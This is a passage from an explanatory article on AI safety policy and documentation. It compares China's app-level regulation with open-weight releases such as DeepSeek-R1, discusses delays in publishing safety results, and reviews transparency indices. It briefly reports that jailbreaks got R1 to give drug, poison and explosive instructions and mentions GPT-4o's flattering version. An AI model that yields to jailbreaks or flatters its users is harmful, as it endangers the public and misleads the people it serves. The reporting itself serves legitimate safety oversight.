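The Chinese approach has advantages. Most people use AI through an application, and a regulator can inspect an application, order changes and punish the company that runs it. Capability thresholds have been hard to apply, even for developers that wanted to apply them. Anthropic spent months trying to determine whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed one and never got a clear answer.

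The government also wants companies to adopt AI quickly. Antipov reports that a state plan aims to raise the use of new intelligent devices and agents above 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A requirement to finish and publish dangerous-capability tests before each release would slow adoption. SemiAnalysis concluded that Chinese safety policy does more to control services already in use than to limit how fast companies develop and release frontier models.

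Regulating applications works badly when developers publish their models' weights, because anyone with suitable computers can then run the models privately, leaving no application to regulate. Most of China's leading developers now publish their weights.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the problem of recall

DeepSeek did more than any other company to start this trend. It released DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. According to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025), nearly every notable model from a Chinese company that year was open, and Chinese engineers and executives repeatedly credited DeepSeek's example.

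DeepSeek published safety evaluations of R1 in September 2025, with a paper in the journal *Nature*, about eight months after people began downloading the model. Google took 34 days to publish its dangerous-capability results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that model ran on Google's own servers, where the company could still have changed or withdrawn it.

*Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, from the newsletter Lingua Sinica, reports that jailbreaks worked on DeepSeek's model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. It attributes this result to DeepSeek's technical papers but doesn't name the specific paper. DeepSeek said that a "risk control system" had solved the problem. The newsletter's researchers doubted this because they had easily got R1, on DeepSeek's own website, to give instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives.

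Even a perfect risk control system would protect only people who use R1 through a service that runs the system. For an open-weight release, the result for the model without that system therefore matters most, and people who downloaded R1 needed that result in January.

A flaw found after release also does more lasting damage when the weights are public. OpenAI replaced its flattering version of GPT-4o for all users in about 24 hours because every copy was on servers it controlled. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it.

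Suppose Heron, the invented chatbot, has open weights and people download it 1,000 times a day. On release day its developer already has a serious weakness in its test results, but it publishes them late. If nine out of ten downloaders switch to a corrected version as soon as they hear of the problem, these are the faulty copies that remain:

| Results published after | Faulty copies made | Copies still in use after the correction |
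|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000 | 100 |
| 42 days | 42,000 | 4,200 |
| 349 days | 349,000 | 34,900 |

A criminal who wants to exploit the weakness has a reason to keep the old version, so the tenth of people who ignore the correction would not be a random sample. The correction would mostly help people who were never going to misuse the model.

Other developers build on open models, and their versions can inherit the original's flaws. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, counts more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. If Alibaba found a flaw in an early Qwen model, it could warn the public, but whoever maintains each derived model would have to decide whether to test and retrain it. Many hobbyists would probably never do so.

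Open weights help with safety documentation because outsiders can test the exact model that the public uses, without needing the developer's permission or wondering whether they were given an earlier checkpoint. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 this way and concluded that it probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, roughly equal to those of Claude Opus 4.6. Z.ai had reported no results from cyber benchmarks. CAISI has also tested DeepSeek's models and found them on average twelve times more vulnerable to attacks than comparable American ones, according to The Decoder.

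An American agency is not a neutral judge of Chinese products, but other laboratories can download the same weights and check its work. However, outside testers usually start on release day, when everyone else gets the model too. A developer could instead offer a model only through its own service at first, publish the safety results, and release the weights a few weeks later. It would lose some time to its competitors, but until it released the weights, it could correct a serious fault in every copy.

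### How complete the published documents are

SemiAnalysis measured whether a result existed and when it appeared. Other researchers have measured what developers put into their documents, or how good their safety work is.

Mamirov and colleagues examined the content of their 100 Hugging Face cards. About 60 per cent covered bias, and roughly the same share included uses for which the model was unsuitable. Only about 20 per cent covered interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's inner workings. The cards were hard to compare because they used 947 different section titles, including 97 for information about how to use a model.

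They separately scored 50 models by having three language models look at search results and vote on whether the developer had covered each subject in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. Safety tests and critical risks made up 45 of the 100 points. Most providers scored below 60 per cent.

The documents for the 50 models lost the most points for coverage of deception tests, missing 148 of a possible 200, or 74 per cent. They missed 62 per cent for hallucinations and 58 per cent for child safety. These figures are approximate at best, because a search engine can overlook a document and the paper is inconsistent about its method. It refers to 23 subjects, but its table of points lists 36.

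The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford University researchers, also measures content, scoring developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about building a model, its risks and its use. In the 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 points, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers changed some of the indicators between the two editions.

Such a score doesn't reflect how late a developer published its documentation. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of the same project, cites the supplement to the *Nature* paper as a source on DeepSeek's training data. People who downloaded R1 in January 2025 didn't have that supplement, which became available in September. The report does apply a strict standard to content, noting that DeepSeek didn't make clear whether it had collected material such as e-books itself or taken it from existing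 datasets.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) tries to judge quality. A review panel graded nine companies in several areas, including six indicators on risk assessment and nine on current harms. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
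| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment but did better on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both beat Meta. China regulates applications more strictly than model capabilities, which could explain this pattern, though three companies are too few to prove it. Nationality is a poor guide to the overall grades, since Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud finished above America's xAI and France's Mistral.

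The panel's grades depend on its members' judgement and cover much more than documents, including Anthropic's military work, which the panel criticised. The index is still a useful check on counts of what documents contain, because a company can cover most of the expected subjects and still do poor safety work. Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI around 80 per cent for completeness, while the panel gave it an F, though the two assessments were months apart.

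### Measuring delays at American companies

None of these indices shows how long American developers usually take to publish a safety document. Free Systems' *Model Cards* has some of the data needed to work this out. It turns the cards of 28 recent models, 24 of them from American developers, into trading cards that readers can compare. It also lists each model's release month, but a month is too coarse to measure most delays. For example, SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.5 was at least six days late, but the model and the card are both dated July 2026.

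The date a card first appeared is often even harder to find than the release date, because Google's index shows only a card's latest update and SpaceXAI put a new date on the cover when it revised the Grok 4.5 card. Archived web pages can help only if someone saved them at the time. SB 53 already requires developers to state the release date in their transparency reports. If they also had to state when they first published the report, anyone could calculate the lag.
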